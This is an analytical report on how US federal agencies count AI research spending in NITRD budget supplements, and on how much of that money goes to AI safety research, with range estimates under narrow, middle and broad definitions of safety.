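NIH is different. Its spending on all computing research in 2024 rose by only $88 million between editions, while its AI figure rose by $210 million. At least some of the increase must therefore be work that was already in the tables and that NIH now counts as AI. The numbers suggest how this happened. Within each edition, NIH counts the same share of its large-scale data spending as AI for all three years, to a tenth of a percent. That share has gone up with every edition in the table:

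| Edition | Years covered | Share of NIH's large-scale data spending counted as AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2020–2022 | 9.6% |
| November 2022 | 2021–2023 | 17.8% |
| November 2024 | 2023–2025 | 30.5% |
| May 2026 | 2024–2026 | 40.3% |

NIH's other program areas follow the same pattern, each with its own share. NIH most likely estimates the AI share for the latest year with final figures and applies it to the next two years. The rising share could mean that medical researchers are using much more AI, that NIH has broadened what it counts as AI, or both. The tables don't show which, but they imply that NIH's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections from an earlier year and could change again by hundreds of millions of dollars. NIH accounted for 59 percent of the crosscut in 2024, so a change in its method can change the government-wide total.

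Both causes seem to apply to the Department of Energy. Its AI figure rose by $70 million more than its spending on all computing research did, so it too probably counted more existing work as AI. It also moved well over $300 million between the two supercomputing areas. That may not have affected the AI total, but it makes spending in either area hard to track over time.

ARPA-H, the health research agency in the table, is the clearest example of how the core AI figure can mislead. It had listed its whole 2024 AI budget of $50.6 million as core AI. In the May 2026 edition, it reported a total of $141.9 million across four program areas, but its core AI spending fell to $27.2 million.

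The reported 2024 total for computing research across all agencies rose by $666 million between editions, less than the rise in AI alone, so probably $200 million or more of the added AI spending was existing work under a new label. The revision also changes estimates of the share of AI money that goes to safety. If agencies spent $100 million on safety research in 2024, that was 3.3 percent of the AI total in the earlier edition and 2.6 percent in the later one.

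### Late reports and a renamed dashboard

The delay between a budget request and its supplement has grown. The White House released the fiscal 2024 budget request on March 9, 2023, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NITRD (2023) dates the matching supplement to November 16, about eight months later. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* reported that the next supplement followed in late November 2024. No other supplement appeared for the next 18 months, so Congress entered fiscal 2026 without this breakdown of the AI research the President had requested.

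The delay also kept the lower 2024 figure in circulation. Fiscal 2024 ended in September 2024, but the actual total wasn't available until about 20 months later. Until then, the latest official figure was $3.0 billion.

One version of NITRD's web page on AI investments, which runs to the 2025 request, gives the older total for 2024. Its introduction describes the figures as nondefense spending, which was true when NITRD began collecting them. But the $3,316.1 million listed for the 2025 request includes about $676 million for defense. A reader who relied on the description and added a separate defense figure would count that money twice.

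By October 2026 NITRD also linked to an "SI R&D Federal Investments Dashboard" ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). This is almost certainly the AI dashboard under a new name. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The group that links to the dashboard is now called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group, but it dates from 2018, and its listed activities include the requests for comments on the AI strategic plan. The dashboard covers the same broad mix of AI spending as before, and NITRD still describes it as nondefense. It isn't a budget for research on "superintelligence" as AI researchers generally use the word, to mean systems far more capable than people.

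## How a safety project is sorted into a program area

Each agency sorts its own research into the program areas that form the columns of the budget tables, a process NITRD calls "mapping." NITRD gives agencies definitions and a few examples, but the supplement contains only the totals, so outsiders usually have to infer where a particular safety project went.

### The rule, step by step

An agency with a project to report has to do four things:

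1. Choose a program area. In its fiscal 2026 definitions, NITRD tells agencies to use the one "that is most specific to that activity".
2. Enter the project's full cost in that area's column.
3. If the column is AI, stop there. The project is core AI.
4. If it is any other column, work out how much of the project is AI research and enter that amount again in the crosscut table.

In the supplement, the National Science and Technology Council confirms the second and fourth steps. The main tables include "100% of the funding" for programs outside the AI area, and the crosscut table repeats only the "AI-applicable fractions" of that funding.

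Suppose a quarter of a $2 million robotics grant goes to machine learning. The agency enters $2 million under robotics and $0.5 million in the crosscut table, so the grant adds $0.5 million to the government's AI total. If the agency had entered it under AI, the grant would have added the full $2 million.

Official documents word the first step differently. NITRD's page on AI investments describes core AI as work with a "primary emphasis" on AI, so the test is what most of the project is about. Under the "most specific" wording, the test is which definition fits the project most closely. The two tests usually give the same result, but a project that is mostly machine learning and entirely about robots could count as AI under the first and robotics under the second.

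The Council also writes about programs and portfolios rather than individual grants, so a grant is probably sorted into the same area as the program that funds it, even if its subject is closer to another area.

NITRD gives agencies five pairs of examples to help them separate AI from its neighbors:

| Report under AI | Report under another area |
|---|---|
| Security problems unique to AI, such as "the ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals" | AI that supports cybersecurity research (cyber security and privacy) |
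| General methods for machine vision | Robots, even if they use machine vision (robotics) |
| Algorithms for processing human language | The broad problem of human-machine interaction (human interaction) |
| Research that is primarily machine learning | The wider system for managing and analyzing data (large-scale data) |
| Chips designed for neural networks | General research on brain-inspired computing (R&D for high-capability computing) |

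NITRD adds that autonomous systems without a physical body belong under AI. Research on a software agent that books flights would be classed as AI, while research on a warehouse robot running similar software would be classed as robotics.

The security pair is the most useful one for finding safety research. Like the three definitions of safety research, it distinguishes protecting an AI system from using AI to protect something else. If every agency followed it strictly, all research on attacks against AI systems would be counted as core AI.

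The definitions are less helpful. The definition of the AI area that agencies used to compile the 2026 figures includes "ensuring safety and security" along with five other aims. The six aims closely paraphrase the strategic plan's first six strategies, which is probably what NITRD means when it says that its accounting "aligns" AI investments with the plan, but the budget tables put all six in one column. The AI definition in the May 2026 supplement doesn't mention safety, but agencies didn't use that definition to compile the figures.

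Several other definitions could cover safety research. Cyber security and privacy includes the "trustworthiness" of computing technologies, and robotics includes "safe human-robot interaction". Networked physical systems are supposed to be "highly-reliable", the software area covers assurance, and R&D for high-capability computing covers trust and transparency. An official could reasonably put a safety project in at least six of the 12 areas.

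### Four programs and where they probably went

The best public evidence on individual programs is an appendix to the November 2024 supplement, *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (National Science and Technology Council, 2024; "IWG" means interagency working group). The appendix lists research programs by program area but gives no funding amounts. Within the AI area, it groups programs by the research plan's nine strategies, with 17 entries under the safety strategy. Some of these fit poorly, such as an NIH advisory committee on emerging biotechnologies and NASA's work to protect aviation from fake GPS signals.

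The same program can appear in several places on the list. NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, for instance, is listed under communication networks, AI and cybersecurity. The list therefore shows where officials thought a program was relevant, which suggests but doesn't prove where its money went. Except where noted, the placements below are inferences.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program has funded research on how to make machine learning systems safe. By NITRD's rule it should be core AI, because its main subject is machine learning and the definition of the area includes safety. But the program doesn't appear among the AI entries on the 2024 list. NSF may have reported the money through a broader program that is listed, such as its core program on information and intelligent systems. In that case the grants would still be core AI, but nobody could identify them from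 the list. A grant on learned controllers for drones would be harder to place, since robotics or networked physical systems might be the more specific area.

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control program aims to help physical systems respond to events their designers didn't predict, such as damage to a vehicle. The Council lists it under AI, in the group for the safety strategy, although it is effectively a robot safety program and NITRD's example about robots would put it under robotics. DARPA's budget supports the Council's placement, because the agency reported no robotics spending for any year from 2023 to 2026. The program is therefore most likely core AI. The AI entries also include Foundational Research in Robotics, a program of NSF and the Department of Agriculture.

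The choice of column matters for robot safety because agencies count very different shares of their robotics spending as AI. In 2024 NSF counted half, while the Defense Department counted $2.8 million out of $346.9 million, or less than 1 percent. A robot safety project filed under robotics could therefore have half its funding included in the AI total at NSF and almost none at the Defense Department. The Defense Department's low share is also why only 10 percent of all robotics spending counted as AI that year. Without that department, the share would have been 31 percent.

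DARPA evidently divided the money for its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program between AI and large-scale data, perhaps because it came from more than one line of the agency's budget. The National Science and Technology Council cited the program's completion as one reason for the planned cut in DARPA's large-scale data spending and also for a cut in the AI column. Judged by its subject, the whole program should be core AI, because defending AI systems against deceptive inputs is a security problem unique to AI. DARPA had no crosscut entry, so the part under large-scale data was never counted in the AI total.

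Other agencies put similar research under cybersecurity. The Council lists two such programs there and not under AI. One is the Department of Homeland Security's program to protect its machine learning models from adversarial attacks. The other is the intelligence community's program to detect trojans, which are hidden malicious behaviors planted in AI systems. By NITRD's example, both belong under AI. Homeland Security counted about two-thirds of its 2024 cybersecurity spending as AI, so the AI total probably includes some of the money for its program through the crosscut. But that fraction may also include the department's work on using AI to detect cyberattacks, which isn't AI safety research, and the table doesn't separate the two.

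NIST studies how to measure users' trust in AI and how people and AI systems affect the outcome when they work together. The Council lists this research under AI, in the group for human-AI collaboration. That seems right, because the research is about AI in particular and not the "broad problem" of human-machine interaction. If NIST had filed it under human interaction, it would probably have been left out of the AI total, since NIST counted none of its spending in that area as AI in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

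The Air Force Research Laboratory has a comparable program, Trust and Influence, which studies trust between people and machines working as a team. It is listed under cybersecurity, apparently because it also studies how to protect people from "information-based threats". The Defense Department counted 17 percent of its cybersecurity spending as AI in 2024 but only 1.5 percent in the 2026 request. NSF's Human-Centered Computing program is listed under both AI and human interaction. Between them, the three agencies' research on how people work with machines appears under three program areas.

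### How agencies calculate the AI fraction

An agency could calculate the AI-related part of a program area by adding up the funding for relevant projects or by multiplying the area's total by a percentage. NITRD's published definitions don't specify a method, but the figures contain strong clues about how agencies do it.

NIH is the most important case because it supplied 53 percent of the 2025 crosscut. Its AI share of large-scale data is constant within each edition but changes between editions. The table compares that area with four others, and the last column gives the 2024 share from the previous edition.

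| NIH program area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2024, previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale data | 40.3% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 30.5% |
| Human interaction | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| High-capability infrastructure | 24.3% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| R&D for high-capability computing | 64.9% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 33.2% |
| Communication networks | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 36.7% |

The tiny differences within a row come from rounding. NIH has AI entries in 11 program areas outside the AI column. In each of them, multiplying the 2026 request by the 2024 AI share gives the published 2026 figure to within $0.1 million.

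NIH almost certainly applied fixed percentages to its 2025 and 2026 totals, because counting projects would be very unlikely to produce this result. The 2026 request would cut NIH's spending on communication networks by 35 percent from the 2025 estimate and its spending on computing education by 51 percent. Cuts that large and uneven would normally end some AI projects and spare others, which would change the shares at least slightly.

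The 2024 percentages could still be based on actual projects, since NIH knew by then what it had funded. The changes between editions suggest that NIH re-sorted some projects. Its 2024 total for communication networks nearly tripled, from $27.8 million to $75.1 million, while the AI part fell from $10.2 million to $7.4 million. Applying a new percentage to the old total couldn't have raised the total, so NIH must have moved projects into the area or redrawn its boundaries.

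No public NIH guidance on the NITRD tables seems to settle the matter. The closest is the agency's explanation of its main public reporting system, which sorts medical research into more than 280 categories such as asthma and neuroscience. In that system, NIH uses text-mining software to assign projects to categories and counts each project's full cost in every category it matches. The agency says there is "no accurate and uniform way" to divide one project's cost among several topics.

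That seems to contradict the crosscut, where agencies are supposed to report fractions. The two could be compatible if NIH finds the projects that match both AI and, say, large-scale data, and counts each one in full. The fraction would then describe the program area rather than any single project. The public system also publishes final figures for one year and estimates for the next two, as the NITRD tables do. This makes it plausible that NIH uses its software to produce the 2024 shares and then projects them forward, but the explanation doesn't mention NITRD, so it neither confirms nor refutes this.

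If the two systems are connected, the shares may soon change again, because NIH (2026) changed its reporting method starting in fiscal 2025 to reduce double counting. NIH warned that some of the resulting decreases reflect the new method rather than actual cuts.

NSF's figures also point to percentages, and rather rough ones. In the May 2026 edition, its AI shares are almost all multiples of ten:

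| NSF program area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cyber security and privacy | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Robotics | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Large-scale data | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Software | 10% | 20% | 20% |

NSF has 31 AI entries outside the AI column for the three years, and 29 of them match a multiple of 10 percent of the program area's total, once supplemental funds are left out of the 2024 totals. Both exceptions are for education. Somebody at NSF probably estimated a percentage for each program area and year, perhaps after looking at the projects, since counting project by project wouldn't produce such round numbers. In the previous edition, nearly all the shares were whole percentages, such as 52 percent of robotics in 2023 and 53 percent in 2024, so NSF seems to have switched to coarser estimates.

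Rounding to the nearest ten can make a share up to five percentage points too high or too low. For NSF's large-scale data spending in 2024, that is an error of up to about $10 million. NIH and NSF together supplied three-quarters of the 2024 crosscut, so most of the money in that table probably depends on such percentages.

Not every agency works this way. The Department of Energy's AI share of R&D for high-capability computing rises from 16 percent in 2024 to 17 percent in 2025 and 23 percent in 2026, which looks more like a count of actual programs. ARPA-H, the health research agency, counted all of its 2024 spending on human interaction and large-scale data as AI. Evidently an agency can count a program entirely as AI research and still consider its main emphasis to be something else.

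NSF also publishes its own AI total, which shows how much the counting method matters. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's fiscal 2026 budget request, gives $635.7 million for 2024 and $655.2 million for the 2026 request, an increase of 3 percent. NSF's total in the NITRD tables, including the crosscut, falls 37 percent, from $824.9 million to $516.7 million. Part of the gap arises because NSF's own 2024 figure is a spending plan, while NITRD's is final. That can't explain why NSF's own figure is the lower of the two for 2024 and the higher for 2026. The agency notes only that its AI funding may overlap with other topics.

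Fixed percentages often make it impossible to trace safety research beyond the program area. If an NIH project on the reliability of medical AI is in the large-scale data column, it can't be counted in or out of the 40.3 percent that counts as AI in 2026, because that year's figure isn't based on a list of projects. NIH could end the project, or start ten more like it, and the AI share in its estimates would stay the same until the agency next recalculated it.

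## Estimating what the safety strategy receives

The budget tables don't break spending down by strategy. The government has also published lists of AI research by strategy, but the two most recent give no amounts for the programs they group under the safety strategy. An estimate has to start from these lists, to see which programs officials had in mind, and then look for the programs' budgets elsewhere. Few of those budgets can be found, so most of any estimate rests on assumptions about the remaining programs.

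### Three official lists

The White House released the earliest list, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, on November 20, 2019. OSTP's press release, copied in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), called it the first periodic compilation of federal AI research in line with the national strategy. The report is organized by the eight strategies of the 2019 plan, then by sector and agency. MeriTalk's trade-press article *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds* says the report highlights 23 agencies, and quotes its description of its entries as "highlights" offering "a glimpse" of federal research. Any total built from these highlights would be too low by an unknown amount.

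The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) covers each agency's work under the nine strategies of the 2023 plan. Its safety chapter lists 20 activities from 11 agencies but gives no dollar amounts. The Council warned that the report left out some smaller and classified work.

A summary table has an X wherever an agency put "some level of effort" into a strategy, and the kind of work behind an X varies widely. DARPA has an X under safety partly for its research on an AI system that warns landing aircraft about objects on or near the runway. In eight test flights, the system gave no false alarms and missed nothing. Two other agencies have an X under safety for work that was not research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public which policies could make AI accountable and received 1,476 comments, and the Department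 of Veterans Affairs considered how to fit AI safety into its internal rules.

The report has one chart of spending, which shows core AI and the AI crosscut for the whole government. The Council wrote that growth since fiscal 2018 reflected a commitment to "advancing safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI". But the chart doesn't separate spending on safe AI from other AI spending, so the growth could have come entirely from other research.

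The third list is the appendix the Council published with the budget supplement in November 2024. Its AI section has about 231 entries, 17 of them on safety, and again gives no amounts.

The two lists from 2024 use the same edition of the plan and came out four months apart, so one would expect their safety sections to look alike. Only four activities seem to be in both:

- NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program
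- Air Force tests of target-recognition software
- NASA's work on aviation cybersecurity
- an NIH advisory committee on emerging biotechnologies

Some turnover is natural because the progress report covers the past four years and the appendix describes priorities for 2025. But officials also moved continuing work from one strategy to another. The Council listed NIST's AI Safety Institute under safety in July and under ethics and partnerships in November. A project on verifying and validating AI at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency apparently moved from safety to ethics, though it closely matches the text of the safety strategy. The Department of Transportation was not marked under safety in July but had two research centers listed there in November.

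The 2019 plan used DARPA's program on robustness against deception as an example of the safety strategy, but the 2024 progress report lists the program under shared datasets. This is probably because DARPA had released a public testbed and other tools from it.

The 17 safety entries in the appendix are also a poor match for the strategy. Judged by their descriptions, six clearly meet the middle definition, which covers research mainly about the safety or security of AI systems themselves:

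- the Army's work on assurance for an autonomous Apache helicopter
- the Air Force's target-recognition tests
- DARPA's program on hybrid algorithms for trustworthy autonomy
- DARPA's Learning Introspective Control
- a Department of Transportation center on the safety of automated systems
- NIST's work on assessing and managing the security of machine learning

Most of the others use AI to protect something else, or concern privacy, vehicles or cybersecurity in general. An Air Force project on navigation is impossible to judge because it has the same description as the Apache project, presumably pasted in by mistake. None of the 17 entries describes research on keeping AI systems under human control, the subject of the narrow definition. At least five entries under other strategies meet the middle definition, and four of those are at NIST.

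### Does the accounting "align" with the plan?

NITRD says on its AI investments page that its accounting "aligns AI R&D investments with the key strategies" of the 2019 plan. This is true in a weak sense, because the definition of the AI program area follows the plan's first six strategies.

The tables have a single column for the $1,954.5 million requested for core AI in 2025, so readers can't use them to find the funding for each strategy, although most would take the statement on the same page to mean that they could.

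The 2024 lists also count against the idea that officials know which strategy each program serves and just haven't published the amounts. If the lists had included budgets, the AI Safety Institute's money would have been in the safety figure in July but not in November. The Council would also have had to decide whether to split the money between ethics and partnerships or count it twice. The lists give useful examples of the plan's strategies, but programs are sorted too inconsistently to use them for accounting.

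NITRD does publish amounts for one named initiative, the National AI Research Institutes, as a 2020 law requires. The institutes received $118.5 million in 2023 and $69.0 million in enacted funding for 2024, and the request for 2025 was $72.3 million. The appendix's safety section includes one of these institutes, which is supported by NSF and the Department of Homeland Security. The tables don't show its share of the money because they break the amounts down by agency, not by institute. The institute works on protecting critical systems from cyberattack, so it probably wouldn't count under the middle definition anyway.

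### A floor from two named programs

Two federal programs with a clear safety purpose have published funding amounts. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had about $11 million before the President's fiscal 2027 request, which would raise that to $27 million. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program announced its first round of awards, totaling $10.9 million, in October 2023. According to the Council, anyone in the program who claims a system is safe must provide "rigorous evidence" through mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments.

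Together the two come to almost $22 million, which is slightly too high for a floor. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, are partners in the NSF program, so some of its $10.9 million probably wasn't federal money. If they paid half, the total would be about $16 million. NIST's center also does some work outside the definition, such as checking Chinese models for propaganda, and the two amounts come from different years. Rounded down, $15 million is a reasonable floor under the middle definition for a year in which both programs are active.

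Under the narrow definition, the lower bound is zero. Some of NSF's individual grants may well be about keeping AI under human control, but that is not the main aim of either program as a whole.

The real amount is probably far above either floor. Both floors leave out DARPA's programs, the Army's helicopter project, the nuclear weapons agency's verification research and any safety grants NSF makes through its general programs. They also leave out research on detecting hidden behaviors in AI models, for which NIST runs a public challenge on behalf of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). IARPA's part of the funding for this research is also missing from the AI total.

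A minimum estimate based on so few programs can also give a false impression of growth. The increase requested for NIST's center would raise the two-program total by 73 percent, from about $22 million to $38 million, even if every other agency's spending stayed the same.

The two amounts give a rough idea of how much safety's share varies between agencies. The NIST center's $11 million is about 23 percent of the $47.1 million in core AI that NIST reported for 2025, assuming that NIST reports the center there. NSF's $10.9 million is only 1.3 percent of the agency's AI total for 2024. NIST's share would be a bad guide to the rest of the government, because NIST has a center for safety and is small, with NSF's AI total about 16 times as large.

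### The ceiling, and why a ninth of it means nothing

The upper limit on the safety strategy's funding is the whole AI total, which the National Science and Technology Council put at $4,191.3 million for 2025. This limit applies only to spending that agencies reported and labeled as AI. The total is a poor estimate of safety spending because the AI area includes work far removed from safety, such as predicting the damage from asteroid impacts.

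A more realistic ceiling leaves out agencies that mostly apply AI to other problems. Health agencies account for $1,473 million of the total, and the Departments of Agriculture and Veterans Affairs for another $160 million. NIH is by far the largest of these, and its only safety entry in the 2024 appendix is the advisory committee. Without these agencies and a few small ones, nine lines in the tables remain:

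| Agency | AI total for 2025, $ millions |
|---|---|
| NSF | 890.1 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 560.2 |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 530.6 |
| DARPA | 323.9 |
| Nuclear weapons agency | 85.5 |
| NIST | 55.5 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 41.6 |
| NASA | 22.0 |
| Department of Transportation | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **2,515.4** |

That is 60 percent of all reported AI spending. The most doubtful exclusion is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI and reported $38.3 million of core AI for 2025. If much of this pays for methods of testing the safety of these devices, FDA could be spending more on AI safety than NIST's center does. Neither 2024 list has FDA under the safety strategy, but that is weak evidence for excluding it, because FDA supplied no AI entries for either list.

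Dividing the AI total equally among the strategies uses no information about safety research, only the number of headings in the plan. A ninth of the 2025 total is about $466 million. Dividing the same money by the seven strategies of the 2016 plan gives $599 million, and dividing it by the eight of the 2019 plan gives $524 million. The strategy on international collaboration added in 2023 therefore lowers the safety estimate by $58 million. An equal split also implies that the Department of Agriculture spends $12 million a year on AI safety, more than the budget of the NIST center.

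Counting entries in the appendix isn't much better, because entries differ in size. The safety strategy has 17 of about 231 entries, or 7.4 percent, and the same share of the AI money would be $308 million. Counting only the 11 entries that clearly meet the middle definition, wherever they appear, lowers the estimate to about $200 million. But NIST has five of those 11 entries and only 1.3 percent of the AI money. It lists many small projects separately, while Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, one of NSF's largest programs, is a single entry.

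Another possible estimate is the AI-related part of the cyber security and privacy area, which was $199.9 million for 2025. By NITRD's rule, this money should go mostly to AI that helps defend computer networks, which isn't AI safety research. The figure is close to the result from counting 11 entries only by coincidence, so the match doesn't make either number more reliable.

### A range for each definition

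The remaining option is to assume what share of AI spending goes to safety and state the assumption. For 2025, the narrow and middle ranges below use the nine agencies' $2,515 million, and the broad range uses the full $4,191 million because health agencies also study bias and reliability in AI.

| Definition | Floor from named programs | Assumed share | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: keeping AI under human control | None | 0.2–1% | $5–25 million |
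| Middle: safety or security of AI as the main aim | About $15 million | 2–10% | $50–250 million |
| Broad: safety, security or trustworthiness as one aim | About $15 million | 5–25% | $210 million–$1.05 billion |

The shares are judgments, though some evidence limits them. For the middle definition, 2 percent is slightly more than the share of NSF's AI spending that went to its dedicated program alone. A lower figure would mean that the other large agencies fund almost no safety research, which is hard to believe given the DARPA and Army programs on the 2024 list. At 10 percent, NSF would be spending $89 million, about eight times the first round of its dedicated program, and DARPA would be spending $32 million. That is possible if many safety grants are hidden in general programs. A share well above 10 percent would mean that officials overlooked a large body of safety research when they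 compiled both lists, even though they had a heading for it.

The narrow range has the least evidence behind it. It assumes that a tenth of the middle amount goes to research on human control. The 2024 appendix lists no such program under the safety strategy, though some NSF grants and defense projects presumably fit. The true share could be half the assumed tenth or several times as much.

For the broad definition, the lower limit of 5 percent is about the share of appendix entries that meet the stricter middle definition. The upper limit is as high as 25 percent because the broad definition counts a whole project even when safety is only one of its aims. For example, the appendix includes a Department of Agriculture program that improves crops and also encourages research on explainable AI. A reviewer could reasonably count the program's whole budget, although most of the money presumably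 goes to plant breeding.

The best single estimate for 2025 is about $100 million under the middle definition, or 2.4 percent of reported AI spending. The actual amount could easily be half or twice that.

### What changes the estimate most

The choice of definition affects the estimate more than anything else. Moving from the middle definition to the broad one roughly quadruples the top of the range, and much of the difference comes from projects with several aims. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, for example, funds work ranging from detecting deepfakes to making AI systems less prone to hallucination, according to the Council, but it isn't specifically an AI program. NSF reported $109.9 million under cyber security and privacy for 2025 and counted $44.0 million of that as AI. Under the middle definition, only grants mainly about the safety of AI systems would count, which might be a small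 part of the $44.0 million. Under the broad definition, a generous reviewer might include most of it. This choice could change the total by more than the two named programs combined.

Under the middle definition, the estimate depends mostly on the share of AI spending that goes to safety at NSF, DARPA, the rest of the Defense Department and the Department of Energy (including the nuclear weapons agency). They have 95 percent of the nine agencies' AI money, and each percentage point added to the safety share across all nine raises the estimate by $25 million. The best public information is about NIST, but its entire AI total is $55.5 million, so knowing exactly how much it spends on safety would barely narrow the range. A reliable figure from NSF or the Defense Department could narrow it a great deal.

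Uncertainty about the AI total affects the estimate less than uncertainty about the share that goes to safety. The 2024 total rose by 30 percent between editions of the budget supplement, and any estimate based on a fixed share would have risen by the same percentage. The high and low shares for the middle definition, by contrast, differ by a factor of five.

Fixed shares also can't show whether safety spending is rising or falling. The nine agencies' AI requests for 2026 total $1,799 million, more than a quarter below the 2025 estimate, so the same shares would reduce the middle range to $36–180 million. But this assumes that agencies would cut safety research as deeply as everything else. The administration has stated an interest in interpretability, control and robustness, so safety research could have held steady or even grown while the request cut AI research as a whole.

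### Outside estimates and other methods

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory reported in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research, based on a count of papers published from 2017 to 2022. The same share of the 2025 federal AI total would be $84 million, close to the $100 million estimate above.

The similarity is only mildly reassuring. The observatory counted papers from around the world, including work that the US government didn't fund. Papers also differ greatly in cost, since one might report a mathematical proof and another a series of test flights. Safety research's share of the money would be lower than its share of papers if it needs less equipment than the average AI project, but it could be higher if the research includes many tests on aircraft and vehicles.

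The methods discussed so far give very different answers for the same year:

| Method | Result for 2025, $ millions |
|---|---|
| Adding up the two named programs | 22 |
| Applying safety's share of AI papers to the AI total | 84 |
| Applying the share of appendix entries that meet the middle definition | 200 |
| Using the AI-related part of cyber security and privacy | 200 |
| Applying the safety strategy's share of appendix entries | 308 |
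| Dividing the AI total by nine | 466 |

The highest result is about 21 times the lowest, although the arithmetic is correct in every row. Adding up named programs counts only safety research that has its own budget line or public announcement, so the estimate is low. Applying a share to the AI total includes research that nobody has publicized, but it assumes a safety project costs as much as the average AI project. Using the cybersecurity area measures spending on a different subject.

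Estimates can also differ in when they count the money. Suppose the $10.9 million in NSF awards pays for three years of research. Counting the money when NSF commits it puts all $10.9 million in the first year, which is closer to how the budget tables work. Spreading it over the three years, at about $3.6 million a year, better reflects how much research is under way in a given year. If NSF made no new awards in the second year, the first method would show its safety funding falling to zero, although the same researchers would still be at work.

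## Why spending is not reported by strategy

Agencies don't report their AI spending by strategy, so funding for the safety strategy has to be estimated. The clearest reason is that no law requires them to report it that way. Reviews by presidential advisers support two more reasons: NITRD's categories change slowly, and agencies keep their budgets in ways that make consistent figures hard to produce. Officials may also prefer not to attach dollar figures to the plan's priorities, but this is conjecture.

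### What the law requires

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 set up what is now NITRD. The current version in the U.S. Code requires the director of OSTP to establish program areas, which it defines as "major subject areas" for grouping related projects. The director must also send Congress a yearly report, along with the President's budget request, that gives the funding for each agency and each program area over three fiscal years. The budget supplement's main tables follow this requirement closely.

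The act also requires agencies to write strategic plans for computing research, with objectives, a schedule and measures of progress. The plans don't have to include costs. The yearly report must describe how the objectives of the program areas relate to those in the plans. The act doesn't name the AI plan, and even if this reporting requirement covers it, agencies could meet the requirement with a few paragraphs of prose. The six AI focus areas in the budget supplement resemble strategies in the AI plan and may be there partly to meet this requirement.

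The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 deals with AI specifically. Under its text in the U.S. Code, a committee of federal agencies has to:

- write a strategic plan for AI and update it at least every three years
- propose a coordinated AI budget each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, with money balanced so that the initiative can meet its goals
- report to Congress on AI spending within 90 days of the President's budget request

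The report to Congress has to cover two fiscal years and give separate figures for NSF and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services. It doesn't have to show what each goal or strategy receives.

Even a breakdown by the act's goals wouldn't show safety spending separately. The act lists seven subjects for the plan to cover, and one of them combines "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". A spending figure for that subject would combine most of Strategies 3 and 4.

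In the same law, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), Congress created an outside advisory committee to assess whether the balance of funding is right and whether the initiative adequately addresses safety, security and related issues. But the law doesn't require anyone to tell the committee how much money safety receives. The initiative ends on January 1, 2031, and the duty to report on it probably ends then too.

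The third legal instrument is *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which told agencies to treat AI as a research priority. Agencies that fund AI research have 90 days after Congress passes their appropriations to name the programs this priority applies to and estimate what they will spend on each. They send the estimates to OMB and OSTP through NITRD. The order doesn't mention the research plan or its strategies.

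The table shows the amounts that each instrument requires.

| Requirement | Breakdown | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| High-Performance Computing Act: yearly report | By agency and program area | Congress |
| High-Performance Computing Act: budget submissions | By "element" of an agency's computing research | OMB |
| National AI Initiative Act: yearly report | For NSF and five departments | Congress |
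| National AI Initiative Act: coordinated budget | None specified | OMB |
| Executive Order 13859: yearly estimates | By AI program | OMB and OSTP |

None of these laws requires agencies to report spending by strategy. That doesn't fully explain why they leave it out, because they already publish more than the law requires. For example, the AI act requires figures from NSF and five departments, but the May 2026 supplement also includes AI figures for NASA, the Department of Homeland Security and others, and breaks them down by program area.

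A legal duty to report the figure wouldn't guarantee that it came out on time either. The National Science and Technology Council uses the supplement as its annual report under both laws. The AI report for fiscal 2026 was due by the end of July 2025, but the supplement didn't appear until May 2026. The AI plan is also late. Counting three years from the last edition, an update was due in May 2026, and none had appeared by late August.

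### Detailed figures that stay inside government

The White House is supposed to receive much more detailed figures than it publishes. The 1991 act requires each agency to identify every element of its computing research for OMB and state how much of its budget request goes to each one. The 2019 order also requires estimates for individual AI programs. Neither requires the government to publish these amounts.

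If agencies complied, officials in 2024 had amounts for AI programs as well as the list of programs by strategy that they published that November. Combining the two would have given a rough figure for the safety strategy. The Select Committee on AI may have had access to both, since it issued the 2023 plan and, according to the White House, also oversees the coordinated AI budget.

But the detailed figures may be less useful than they sound, because an "element" or a "program" can be very large. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel made up mostly of outside scientists and executives, has been responsible for reviewing NITRD since 2005. According to PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2013), NSF counted the entire budget of its computing directorate as NITRD spending, and the Department of Energy did the same with its advanced scientific computing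 program. If agencies report to OMB at that level, a safety grant would be hidden in a total of hundreds of millions of dollars.

NIH and NSF also seem to calculate much of the AI crosscut using percentages, which they would have little reason to do if they had reliable amounts for every AI program. The White House may therefore have the data to make an estimate but no figure ready to release.

### Categories that change slowly

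NITRD introduced program areas in 1995, two decades before the first AI plan, and they hardly changed for most of that time. PCAST's reviews explain why in unusual detail.

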